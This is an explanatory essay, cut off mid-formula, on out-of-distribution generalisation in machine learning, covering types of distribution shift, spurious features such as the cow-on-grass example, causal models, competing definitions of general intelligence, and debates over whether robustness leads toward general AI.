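# Out-of-distribution generalisation: is robustness to new environments a step toward more general AI?

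## What counts as a new environment for a learning system?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working when the cases it meets differ from those it learned from. Such a system derives its rule from examples instead of receiving it from a programmer, and a rule that fits the examples may not fit later cases. Differences commonly arise, for example when a medical model moves to another hospital or a wildlife camera is set up in a different valley. Researchers have studied the problem mainly as one of reliability. Some also hope that a system able to cope with any change of surroundings must have acquired generally useful concepts, and so is closer to general AI, meaning AI competent across a wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody prepared it for.

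### Training data, test data and the assumption that joins them

To build a program that tells photographs of cows from photographs of camels, developers might collect pictures, label each one, and split them at random into a training set, which they use to adjust the program, and a test set, which they hold back. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that the random split makes both sets follow the same distribution, meaning the same range of possible cases with the same frequencies. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. The distribution behind the training set is the *training distribution*.

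A program that picks up correlations cannot tell on its own which of them reflect causes. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that this does not undermine the test when the data are i.i.d., because every correlation that held in training appears at test time with the same characteristics. The score is then a fair estimate of how the program will do on new pictures from the same source, but not on pictures from any other source.

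*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) defines ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), as follows. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how wrong the model f is on an input x whose right answer is y. The developers want to minimise the risk, R_P(f), which is the average loss over the whole distribution P. They cannot compute it because they have only n examples from P, so training minimises the average loss over those examples instead. As n grows, the sample average approaches the true risk, and a model that does well on the sample will also do well on the distribution, provided the candidate models are not so flexible that some of them fit the sample by luck.

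Now let the model work under a different distribution, Q. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes its risk there as a sum:

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f)

where Δ(f) is the price of moving from P to Q. More pictures from the old source help with the first term. Nothing in the training objective refers to Q, so nothing in it limits the second. ERM may still do well in the new place, but the reason has to lie in some relation between P and Q, and the standard argument for ERM does not supply one.

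### The cow and the grass

An *environment*, or domain, is a setting that produces data in its own way, such as one country's photographs, one hospital or one camera site. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses a thought experiment to show how a learning system can fail in a new environment. Most photographs of cows show green pastures, and most photographs of camels show deserts. A neural network (a program with many adjustable numerical weights) trained on such pictures reaches a low error but then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". Grass is a *spurious feature* in this example, meaning a property that predicts the right answer in training but not in every environment.

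Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries, one where 80% of cow pictures are taken on pasture and another where 90% are. Suppose also that camels stand on sand at the same rates, that each country supplies half the pictures, and that a rule based on the animal's shape is right 82% of the time in both because shape is harder to learn from pixels. On the pooled pictures, a rule based on the background is right 85% of the time, so minimising the average error favours it over the shape rule. Combining the two rules doesn't help if their errors are independent, because the background rule is more likely to be right when they disagree. In a third country, where the background matches the animal in only 10% of pictures, the shape rule is still right 82% of the time, but the background rule is right only 10% of the time.

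In the original data, the accuracy of the grass rule differed between the two countries, while the accuracy of the shape rule stayed the same. But developers commonly shuffle all their examples together before training, and Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling destroys the information that would separate stable properties from spurious ones.

The held-back test set doesn't expose the fault either, because the grass is in those pictures too. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that had to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the positions varied, because it had learned location and ignored shape. A rule that counted white pixels would also have passed the first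 test, because the moons were smaller. They also report that a system trained to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

The well-known example of the cow on the beach comes from a few photographs that Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed to a commercial image-tagging service. The service labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but for a cow on a beach its top five labels included "water" and "beach" and not "cow". The paper, *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, mainly measures performance on pictures from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. A classifier trained on pictures from some sites in the American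 Southwest misidentified 19% of animal pictures from those sites and 41% from new ones, although the species were the same. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double, so the background cannot fully explain the difference.

### Three ways for a distribution to shift

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. The common names for its types depend on which part of the statistics changes. Below, X stands for the input and Y for the right answer.

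In *covariate shift*, the inputs change while the rule connecting them to answers, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night.

In *label shift*, the frequencies of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label, P(X | Y), stays the same. If the cow classifier is moved from a zoo with equal numbers of cows and camels to a dairy farm with one camel, each kind of animal looks the same as before, but an ambiguous silhouette is now far more likely to be a cow.

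*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y | X). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example that the same soft drink has different names in different parts of the United States. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over time.

The term *out-of-distribution* (OOD) properly describes cases that the training distribution does not contain or makes very unlikely. The dairy farm need not produce any such cases. Many papers use the term more loosely, for any mismatch between training and test data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) does this, and also counts the arrival of a new category as concept shift. For example, if a program that can answer only "dog" or "cat" is shown a fox, no available answer is correct.

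Whether the cow on the beach is a covariate shift or a concept shift depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole picture, it is a covariate shift, because the right answer is "cow" on sand as well as on grass. If the input is only the background colour, it is a concept shift, because the same colour no longer predicts the same label. In the arithmetic above, 85% of the green-background pictures in the pooled data showed cows, compared with 10% in the third country. A network that uses only the background therefore faces a harder problem than one that uses the whole picture.

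P(Y | X) also has no determinate value at inputs that never occur, so if the old and new inputs do not overlap, whether the rule has changed between them is undefined. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition of concept shift fails in this case and propose a replacement based on optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching one distribution to another. Zhao warns that people name a shift without checking that the supposedly stable part is stable. For example, someone might call a move to another hospital a covariate shift without checking that its doctors diagnose by the same criteria.

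More can change for systems that act, such as a robot or a game-playing program. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the situations in which the system starts, what it can observe, how the world responds to its actions, and what earns a reward. A robot may face an unfamiliar room, its usual room with a slippery floor, or its usual room with different instructions. The term "out-of-distribution" covers all of these cases without distinguishing between them.

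### How much the developers know about the new place

Two research problems with similar names differ in what information developers have before the system goes into use. In *domain adaptation*, they have some data from the new environment, typically without the right answers attached. For the cow classifier, this would be a set of unlabelled beach photographs. The developers could compare these with the old pictures and adjust the training to account for the differences.

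In *domain generalisation*, developers have labelled pictures from several environments and must produce a classifier for one they have never seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that the developers must assume something stays constant between the old environments and the new one, and different methods assume different things. They regard domain generalisation as the closest approximation to real use, where unforeseen differences are to be expected. A classifier that does well after its developers have used pictures from the new environment has passed an easier test than one that does well without them, so a claim of successful transfer means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

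The developers must also decide how wide a range of environments to prepare for. A common standard is the worst case, which is the model's highest risk over all the environments in some set. Arjovsky and colleagues make their set very large, and remark that it could include environments in which someone switches off the Sun. Zhao notes that the goal becomes impossible if the set admits arbitrary labels, but that a set that is too narrow may leave out the change that matters.

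### Three meanings of "new environment"

So far the task has stayed the same while the environment changed. The system succeeds if it still labels a cow correctly wherever the cow stands. From here on, *robustness* means maintaining performance on the same task when the environment changes, which is what the camera traps test.

A new environment can also consist of familiar parts in a new combination. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) describes systematic compositionality as the ability to produce novel combinations from known components, and success of this sort is called *compositional generalisation*. The cow on the beach is a borderline case. The network has seen both cows and sand, but the combination doesn't change the answer, so a system can succeed by ignoring the sand. "The cow is behind the camel" and "the camel is behind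 the cow" use the same words but mean different things, so a system that has seen only one of these sentences has to work out how the new order changes the meaning, and it can't do that by ignoring part of the input.

In the most demanding sense, the task itself is new and nobody supplies the rules. An example is an unfamiliar board game with no rule book, where the player has to learn from the moves both what is allowed and what counts as winning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) uses the term extreme generalisation for the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. Below it he places broad generalisation, with the example of a robot that enters a random kitchen and makes a cup of coffee, and below that local generalisation, which covers new cases from a known distribution. Chollet also calls local generalisation "robustness",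 a narrower use of the word than the one adopted here.

Chollet also distinguishes between situations that are new only to the system and those that are new to its developers as well. Engineers may have prepared a system for a situation that was absent from its training, in which case they deserve part of the credit for its success. He reserves the term "developer-aware generalisation" for situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered.

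Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in Neural Networks*, divides the field differently, into six steps that run from new samples of the same population to complex applications that require semantic understanding, and observes that writers use the terms in differing and overlapping ways. Large language models learn from so much text that it can be hard to establish that a test is new to them. Sculley and colleagues want these models tested on problems that are not too similar to any training example. They report that every major language model they had tried showed detailed knowledge of standard test datasets from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. *Contamination*, the presence of test items or their equivalents in the training data, can make a model appear to apply what it has learned to new problems when it is only recalling answers.

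Much of the disagreement about robustness and general AI depends on which of these meanings a writer has in mind. If a new environment is another camera site, photographs from a thousand more sites might solve the problem and produce a better wildlife classifier. If it is a game with unknown rules, coping with new environments is already a large part of what people mean by general intelligence, so the claim that it leads there is close to true by definition. The claim worth debating is that whatever makes a system reliable in new surroundings also helps it with new combinations and new tasks.

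One view is that a system needs concepts it can apply in any environment where they hold if it is to transfer reliably, so work on robustness is also work toward general AI. Another is that robustness is a narrower engineering goal, which developers can meet with more data, better testing or outside tools.

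## Why might reliable transfer lead to general concept use?

The case for treating work on robustness as work toward general AI rests on four premises:

1. Shortcuts fail when the surroundings change.
2. What survives every change is the concept itself.
3. A system that has a concept in this durable form can reuse it for new tasks.
4. Reusing concepts for new tasks is most of what people mean by general intelligence.

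If all four premises hold, making a system transfer reliably also moves it toward general intelligence. The argument links the two through *general concept use*, which means applying a concept correctly wherever it holds, including in settings and combinations absent from training. A child who learns "behind" from toys on a carpet can later use it for a cow behind a camel, or for the Moon behind a cloud.

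The cow classifier's grass rule did well in the first two countries and badly in the third, so developers who demand good results in all three have to reject it. This works only if the countries vary enough. If cows stand on grass in every country, the rule passes everywhere and developers don't find out that it is a shortcut.

### What stays the same when the surroundings change

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to expect that some relationships will hold in new environments. Its example is the altitude and average yearly temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of low stations and 20% of high ones are mild in both countries, but that low stations make up 80% of the total in Austria and 40% in Switzerland. A program can then use the same rule in both countries to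 predict temperature from altitude, but not to guess altitude from temperature, because 95% of mild stations are low in Austria and only 75% are in Switzerland.

Statisticians can write the joint distribution of altitude (A) and temperature (T) as P(A)P(T | A) or as P(T)P(A | T), and both are correct within either country. Between the countries, only P(A) changes in the first version, whereas both factors change in the second. The first version is stable because altitude affects temperature but not the reverse.

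A *causal model* describes which variables influence which, and therefore what changes when one of them is altered. In the general form that Schölkopf and colleagues use, each variable gets its value from an assignment

X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)

where PA_i stands for the direct causes of X_i, and U_i for unexplained random influences. An intervention replaces one assignment and leaves the others alone. They add the hypothesis that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of these mechanisms. A system that stored the mechanisms separately would then have little to relearn in a new place, and could adapt from few examples.

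Ordinary data often do not show what causes what. The number of storks in European countries predicts their birth rates reasonably well, but the figures fit equally well with storks bringing babies, babies attracting storks, or economic development affecting both. A government would need a causal model to predict how importing storks would affect the birth rate. To learn a causal model, a system often needs data from several environments or the ability to intervene, and it always needs some assumptions.

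Photographs pose a further difficulty because a program receives only pixels, and nobody tells it which variables to look for. *Causal representation learning* aims to recover both the variables and their causal links from such data. The field is still active, and *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) credits Schölkopf and colleagues with its name. They acknowledged that much remained to be done, and their comparison of model types marks purely statistical models as learnable from data but puts a question mark against causal ones.

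A rule may work across many environments without capturing the concept. If every farmer in the data puts yellow ear tags on cows, a rule based on the tag will work on pasture, sand and snow. A rule based on the texture of the hide might work for live animals in any landscape but fail on a line drawing of a cow. Past examples may also leave open how a concept should extend to a new kind of case, which some researchers call the problem of concept extrapolation. Developers can address the ear tag problem by adding data from farms that don't use tags, and theorists have proved versions of the premise for systems that adapt to every change in a specified set. No finite collection of environments includes every change, but a wider collection comes closer.

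### From a stable concept to a new task

Schölkopf and colleagues compare machines with infants, who understand early that objects persist and behave consistently, and use this understanding when learning new tasks. They want machines to reuse causal mechanisms in the same way. They support this by citing earlier systems that learned more efficiently when they included structural knowledge of their environment.

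Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, develop the idea furthest. They contrast Einstein's equation relating mass and energy, which physicists expect to hold whatever else changes, with an equation for GDP growing by 5% a year, which may fit one country for a while and then fail. They argue that a learning system should separate stable knowledge from passing detail and keep it in small pieces that it can recombine. People do this when they predict how a science fiction story might end, even though no amount of data from their own lives would include its impossible events.

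Many rules fit any finite set of examples, so a learner needs some preference among them. Researchers call this preference an *inductive bias*. A convolutional network, for instance, looks for the same visual pattern at every position in an image. Goyal and Bengio propose further biases, which they take from research on conscious, deliberate thought. They would have a system assume that:

- high-level variables, such as objects and their properties, stand in causal relations to each other;
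- each depends directly on only a few others;
- a change of distribution comes from an intervention on a small part of the whole;
- a piece of knowledge applies to anything of the right type, much as a function in a computer program accepts any suitable argument.

Their everyday example is a driver who chats to a passenger on the usual route home, meets a road block, and has to stop talking and think. Habit is enough while the distribution stays the same, but when it shifts, people have to deliberately recombine what they already know.

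Goyal and Bengio predicted that larger datasets and more computing power would be "important but insufficient" without additional biases. But they also write that a good bias can substitute for extra training data, and that its advantage may shrink when the dataset is very large. They considered how to combine their proposed biases efficiently in one system an open problem. Both also co-wrote the paper by Schölkopf and colleagues, so the two papers should not count as independent support.

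The step from a durable concept to new tasks is the weakest in the argument. A detector that finds cows on every beach and in every barn still only detects whether a cow is present. It may contain no information about whether cows can climb stairs, and the information it does contain may not be in a form that another task can use. Adding environments solves the ear-tag problem but doesn't help here, because the task is the same in all of them.

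AI researchers have made a similar mistake before. Chollet recalls that in the 1970s many people thought chess required the whole range of rational thought, so they expected a machine champion to have general abilities such as planning and learning. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and could do nothing but play chess. People do use general abilities to learn chess, but in Chollet's words "there is no clear path from the specific to the general". The same may be true of robustness. People recognise cows anywhere partly because they know a great deal about animals, but a machine might reach the same accuracy by a method that doesn't help it do anything else.

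### Two definitions of general intelligence

Whether reusing concepts amounts to most of general intelligence depends on what general intelligence is. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed definitions by psychologists and condensed them into the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula. An agent π and an environment μ take turns. The environment supplies an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action. V_μ^π is the total reward the agent can expect, which is never more than 1. Its universal intelligence is

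Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ^π

The sum runs over E, the set of all environments that have this limit on reward and whose probabilities a computer could calculate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment μ, so each additional bit halves that environment's weight.

Three environments with descriptions of 2, 3 and 10 bits have weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the most complex environment and none in the others scores about 0.001. An agent that earns half the reward in each of the two simpler environments and none in the most complex one scores about 0.19. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence, lower than that of a crude program that occasionally tries random actions and keeps a table of which ones earned rewards.

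They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that prefers simple explanations will do better on average if simple environments count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The disagreement matters because other weights could rank the same agents differently. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since K is not computable.

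This kind of definition makes breadth of success central to intelligence, but the sort of robustness tested with camera-trap photographs counts for little under it. A realistic stream of wildlife photographs takes a long program to describe, so success at a thousand new camera sites would add very little to the sum. The definition also leaves out concepts. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities produce success, and they allow that humans may lack some of these capacities.

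Chollet objects to measuring all agents on one absolute scale, and holds that intelligence only makes sense relative to a range of tasks, in practice the tasks that matter to humans. He accepts skill as a measure of success where the task itself is the goal, but argues that skill alone does not show intelligence, which he defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

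I = average over tasks T of [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ_T is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω_T is the value the evaluators place on solving it. C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. P, for priors, is the share of the solution already present in the system before training. E, for experience, is the relevant new information the system receives during training. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that would still be missing given both the untrained system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training.

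In a hypothetical game, the player enters a room with a coloured door and two coloured keys, and must take the key that matches the door. With 20 colours there are 760 possible rooms (20 door colours, 19 wrong keys for each, and two ways to place the keys). One program trains on all 760 rooms and stores the right move for each. Another trains on only ten rooms, where the matching key always happens to be on the left, but still picks the matching key when the positions vary. Both programs play all 760 rooms without a mistake, so they can't be distinguished by a test of skill.

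Chollet's formula does separate them. The program with the stored moves was trained on every test room, so the shortest program that is perfect in training is also perfect in the test. GD is therefore zero, and the program gets no credit for the game. For the program that trained on ten rooms, the shortest perfect solution in training is "take the left key", which fails in half of the rooms. The test requires more than that rule, so GD is above zero, and the experience in the denominator is small. If the designers had built in a preference for matching colours, P would be higher and the credit lower. Adding a 21st colour shows the difference between the programs, because the matching rule works in all 40 rooms whose doors have the new colour and the stored moves work in none of them.

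Chollet gives the example of a lookup table that finds the most similar past situation and repeats the action stored with it. Given unlimited data, the table could master any video game. More data would raise its skill without changing how far it generalises from each example.

Legg and Hutter's definition rewards an agent for trusting the simplest hypothesis, whereas Chollet's gives credit only where the simplest program that fits the training data is not enough. Chollet admits that this may seem counter-intuitive, but argues that to be ready for an uncertain future, a system must keep information it did not need in the past. His definition is closer to general concept use, because the player of the key game earns credit by applying the relation "same colour" in rooms where the easy rule fails. He designed a set of visual puzzles, the ARC tests, to measure this kind of learning.

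### People as the standard of comparison

People are the usual evidence that reliable transfer and general intelligence go together. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Patel (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*) that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He called this the most fundamental problem with them. He said a model could do very well on hard tests but, when told about a bug in its code, introduce a second bug, then bring back the first when told about the second. He suspected that companies choose training tasks with public tests in mind, which raises test scores more than general competence.

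Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever likened current models to the first student. He also considered whether evolution might explain people's advantage over models. He said it could have prepared people for seeing and moving, but hardly for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. If people also learn these newer skills quickly and reliably, he reasoned, they probably have a better way of learning in general. He said he had opinions about how it works but could not discuss them freely.

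He describes the goal much as Chollet does. He said that humans lack a huge amount of knowledge, so a human is not an AGI (artificial general intelligence) if the term means a system that can already do everything. He would call a mind superintelligent if it could learn any job, and he imagined it starting out like a very able and eager 15-year-old.

Thalmann and Schulz (2025) give a less flattering account of how people generalise. Their review of psychology experiments finds that people do so in three ways: applying a simple rule, comparing a new object with remembered ones, and applying an abstract pattern to new material. Some results are impressive. Seven-month-old infants recognise a pattern such as ABA in syllables they have never heard, and adults who have learned two separate patterns of reward can handle their sum at the first attempt.

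Other results show systematic failures in how people generalise. In one experiment, people and rats learned equally well to sort images into categories that depended on two features at once. On new images, the rats did about as well as before, but the people's accuracy dropped substantially. People look for simple rules even where none fits, and tend to approximate a curve with a straight line. They are also slow to stop relying on a feature that no longer matters.

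Research on cognitive training is most directly relevant to whether robustness leads to success on new tasks. People with good working memory also tend to score well on reasoning tests, so psychologists expected that training working memory would improve reasoning. Trainees improved greatly on the tasks they practised but did no better on other tasks, even very similar ones. Two abilities can therefore be correlated across people even if practising one does not improve the other. If robustness and general intelligence are related in this way, as they may be, methods that directly increase robustness would not increase generality.

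Sutskever's analogy has the same difficulty. The student with 10,000 hours of practice is human too, and the analogy only works if that practice doesn't carry over to the rest of the student's career. When Patel asked what the other student had done before their 100 hours of practice, Sutskever answered that such people have "it". The analogy therefore shows that narrow preparation can hide a lack of general ability, in people as well as machines, but it doesn't explain where that ability comes from. His point about mathematics and programming is stronger, but people invented both and may have shaped them to suit their liking for short, explicit rules.

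His claim holds up best on the amount of data. A 15-year-old has met a tiny fraction of the text in a large model's training set, and *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, August 2026) reports that babies still learn language much faster and more efficiently than large language models. The evidence on accuracy with new cases is mixed. Thalmann and Schulz report that neural networks outperform people on several tasks where the new cases vary along familiar dimensions, such as recognising objects. They also cite a 2025 study in which models that handle both text and images did significantly worse than people at logical reasoning, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, though newer models have replaced those.

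Thalmann and Schulz propose that people carry learning from one task to another when both can use the same mental representation, and they deny that people have a universal ability to generalise. For example, playing the flute and playing the piano both use knowledge of musical notes. Applied to machines, their proposal suggests a more modest version of the thesis. Training a system to recognise cows in any surroundings should help with a new task to the extent that the task needs the same representation of a cow. The training might help the system count the cows in a herd, but probably wouldn't help it plan a route across the farm.

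### Is the argument circular?

If general intelligence is success in a wide range of environments, as Legg and Hutter define it, then a system that succeeds in every environment is generally intelligent by definition. The thesis seems empirical only because the meaning of "environment" changes from another camera site in the premises to a new task in the conclusion.

The circularity disappears if we define robustness as good performance on the same task in new surroundings, and generality as quick learning of new tasks. Neither definition includes the other, so experiments can test whether improving robustness also improves generality. Developers could train two wildlife classifiers of the same size on the same number of pictures, but train one with a method that makes it more reliable at new camera sites. They could then give both classifiers a few examples of a task that the developers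 hadn't planned for and the classifiers hadn't been trained on, such as judging which of two animals stands behind the other, and see which learns it faster.

The comparison has to hold size and data constant because a larger model trained on more data may be more robust and also learn new tasks faster, without the robustness causing the faster learning. It should also cover tasks from several domains, as Thalmann and Schulz recommend for any comparison of abilities, since a single new task might happen to suit one of the classifiers. If the more robust classifier regularly needed fewer examples, that would be empirical support for the thesis, which a definition can't provide. If the two learned equally fast, robustness would not be a step toward general AI, though it would still be useful in a wildlife classifier.

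## Why might robustness be only an engineering goal?

A hospital that buys a tumour classifier wants it to work on its own scanners and patients. Developers who can ensure this have solved the hospital's problem, whether or not the classifier is any closer to general intelligence. On the narrower reading, robustness is only this kind of engineering goal. There are four main arguments for that reading, but they don't all fit together. For example, someone who thinks broad data will make transfer unnecessary need not agree that generality requires several further breakthroughs.

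### A reliable classifier still has one task

A tumour classifier that works in every hospital still only classifies tumours. Chollet compares his levels of generalisation with psychologists' models of human ability, which put skill at particular tasks at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and general intelligence at the top. A classifier that works with a scanner its developers did not foresee has gone beyond Chollet's local level, which covers only known distributions, but it has not learned to do any other task.

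Chollet also places all the levels of generalisation on one spectrum, and describes the history of AI as a slow climb up it. This gives some support to the view that robustness is a step toward more general AI, but reaching the levels in order doesn't show that work on one helps with the next.

A better reply comes from *Just Ask for Generalization* (Jang, 2021), which recommends training a network on many related tasks and including a description of the task in the input. To get p(y | x, task = g*), the right output y for an input x on a particular task g*, developers train the network on many other tasks and then ask it for g*, for instance in words. For such a network, a new task is a new input. If it has learned to outline tumours and kidneys on request, a request to outline the spleen is unfamiliar in much the same way as a scan from a new hospital.

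Large language models take their tasks from the input, so the objection applies less to them than to a classifier with fixed labels. But Jang's recipe includes training on many tasks, and that variety may be the only thing that makes the models more general, in which case training on data from more hospitals might contribute nothing.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, separate the two kinds of variety. They treat an environment as a set of rules that determines which actions are available, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A task is a goal within those rules. For an office agent, booking a hotel instead of a train on the same website is a new task, while booking the same train on a website with different buttons and error messages means working in a new environment. They measure how far two environments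 E and E′ differ for an agent by

d(E, E′) = sup_π D( P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′) )

Here z is the record of what the agent sees, does and receives as feedback over a fixed number of steps, π is a way of behaving, and D measures the difference between two distributions. The supremum (sup) is the largest difference across all ways of behaving. If a company rewrites its website's hidden code and every button still does the same thing, the distance is zero and the environment is not new.

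Zhang and colleagues call competence across environments a prerequisite for general agents. That is a weaker claim than saying robustness is a step toward general AI, since an agent could meet the prerequisite and still lack everything else. They also give a reason to expect more from such agents, which have to learn the new rules by experimenting when a familiar action stops working. A tumour classifier with fixed weights never does this. The objection therefore succeeds against robust classifiers, but is much less convincing for agents that have to work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves.

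### Can broad data make transfer unnecessary?

If the training data were broad enough, little that matters would be out of distribution, and a system would rarely need to transfer anything. Jang's essay is an early statement of half of this argument. He thought that large amounts of diverse data matter more for generalisation than "clever model biases", whereas Goyal and Bengio expected that more data would not be enough without such biases. But Jang still wanted networks to go beyond their data, and he was impressed that the image generator DALL-E could draw a banana performing stand-up comedy, because he thought its training data contained no such picture.

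Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutskever, argues this more fully in his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026). He thinks models have improved mainly because companies widened the training data, and doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data. By his estimate, a person encounters about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Companies also hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples and marking schemes. No employer would train a person this way, but a company can spread the cost of training a model over billions of sessions. Much of accountants' and analysts' work is common, so companies can bring it into the training distribution.

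Broad training data also makes success harder to interpret. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, report that recent vision models score close to the maximum on older tests with distorted images, but that it is unclear whether the models generalise better or were trained on the same distortions. They therefore designed six new types of distortion, intended to be unfamiliar even to models trained on images from across the web. The best models matched or outperformed the best human observers, which is hard to attribute to training on those distortions.

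Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave the best reply to the coverage argument in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei*. He said that Anthropic builds training environments "because we want to generalize", not to cover every skill. He cited as a precedent the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text, and getting better at that text did not help much with other kinds. The model began to generalise with GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the web. When Amodei gave GPT-2 a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern with a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that list. He expects the same from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, as companies extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

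Partial coverage can be enough in a small, controlled setting. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports experiments with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each task corresponded to a direction in space, and the network had to work out the task from examples in its input. The researchers trained networks on directions within a chosen angle of a fixed one and tested them on all directions. Once the angle reached about 120°, out of a possible 180°, the networks did well across the full range. But directions within 120° of the North Pole cover three quarters of a globe, and the share is larger in spaces with more dimensions. Training therefore left out only a small part of a set of tasks that was much more regular than office work.

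Patel was not convinced by Amodei, and asked why companies pay to teach models particular programs such as Slack if models can learn on the fly. He had made a similar point in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he called training on checkable outcomes "doomed" if a human-like learner was close. Amodei's answer about GPT-2 explains why a company might want many environments, but it doesn't show that the current ones have had the same effect.

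The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. In *Corecraft* (2026), researchers at Surge AI, a company that makes reinforcement learning environments, trained a model in one simulated customer-support workplace. The model's pass rate on new tasks in that workplace rose from 25% to 37%, and it also gained 4.5% and 7.4% on two outside tests. The larger outside gain was on a test of retail customer service, which is close to what the model was trained on. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, judges that generalisation from reinforcement learning still seems fairly limited. If it stays limited, companies may have to construct data for most parts of a complicated job such as AI research.

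The world also changes after training. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two researchers defend the "big world hypothesis", which holds that an agent has to keep updating its approximations because the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator. Zhao adds that the task rule, the tool interface or the safety policy can still change after broad pretraining, and that a model's own behaviour can alter the data it later encounters.

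Patel too accepts that some jobs involve problems far from any training data every day. He counts software engineering among them, and even bets that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. So coverage may well replace transfer for common, stable tasks, but it is a poor substitute where the work is rare or keeps changing.

### Leaving novelty to the surrounding system

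A doctor looks up an unfamiliar drug. Developers can similarly connect a model to a search engine, give it a calculator for long multiplications, and let it pass a question to a person or decline to answer. The system then handles new situations, even if the model alone would not.

*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for this approach. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt for many uses. Their training has several stages, typically pretraining on a huge collection of text or images, fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, and further training on people's preferences. Each stage k has its own distribution D^(k), so Wang and colleagues define out-of-distribution (OOD) separately for each. An input is OOD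 for stage k if it is unlikely under D^(k), for instance if its probability is below a threshold τ_k. It is OOD for the whole model if it is OOD for any stage that matters for the task.

A programming request in a strange format may resemble plenty of pretraining text but nothing in the fine-tuning examples. If the model fails, it has failed to follow the instruction, so looking up facts about programming won't help. A definition that treats pretraining and fine-tuning data separately is more useful here than one based on a single training distribution, though outsiders often can't apply it because companies keep their pretraining data private.

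The next step is the *parameter coverage ceiling*, a proposed limit on what developers can achieve by adjusting the model. A model's parameters, written θ, are its adjustable weights. For a set Θ of possible parameter settings, Wang and colleagues define the reachable inputs as

R_ε(Θ) = { x : there is a θ′ in Θ with E[L(f_θ′(x), y)] ≤ ε }

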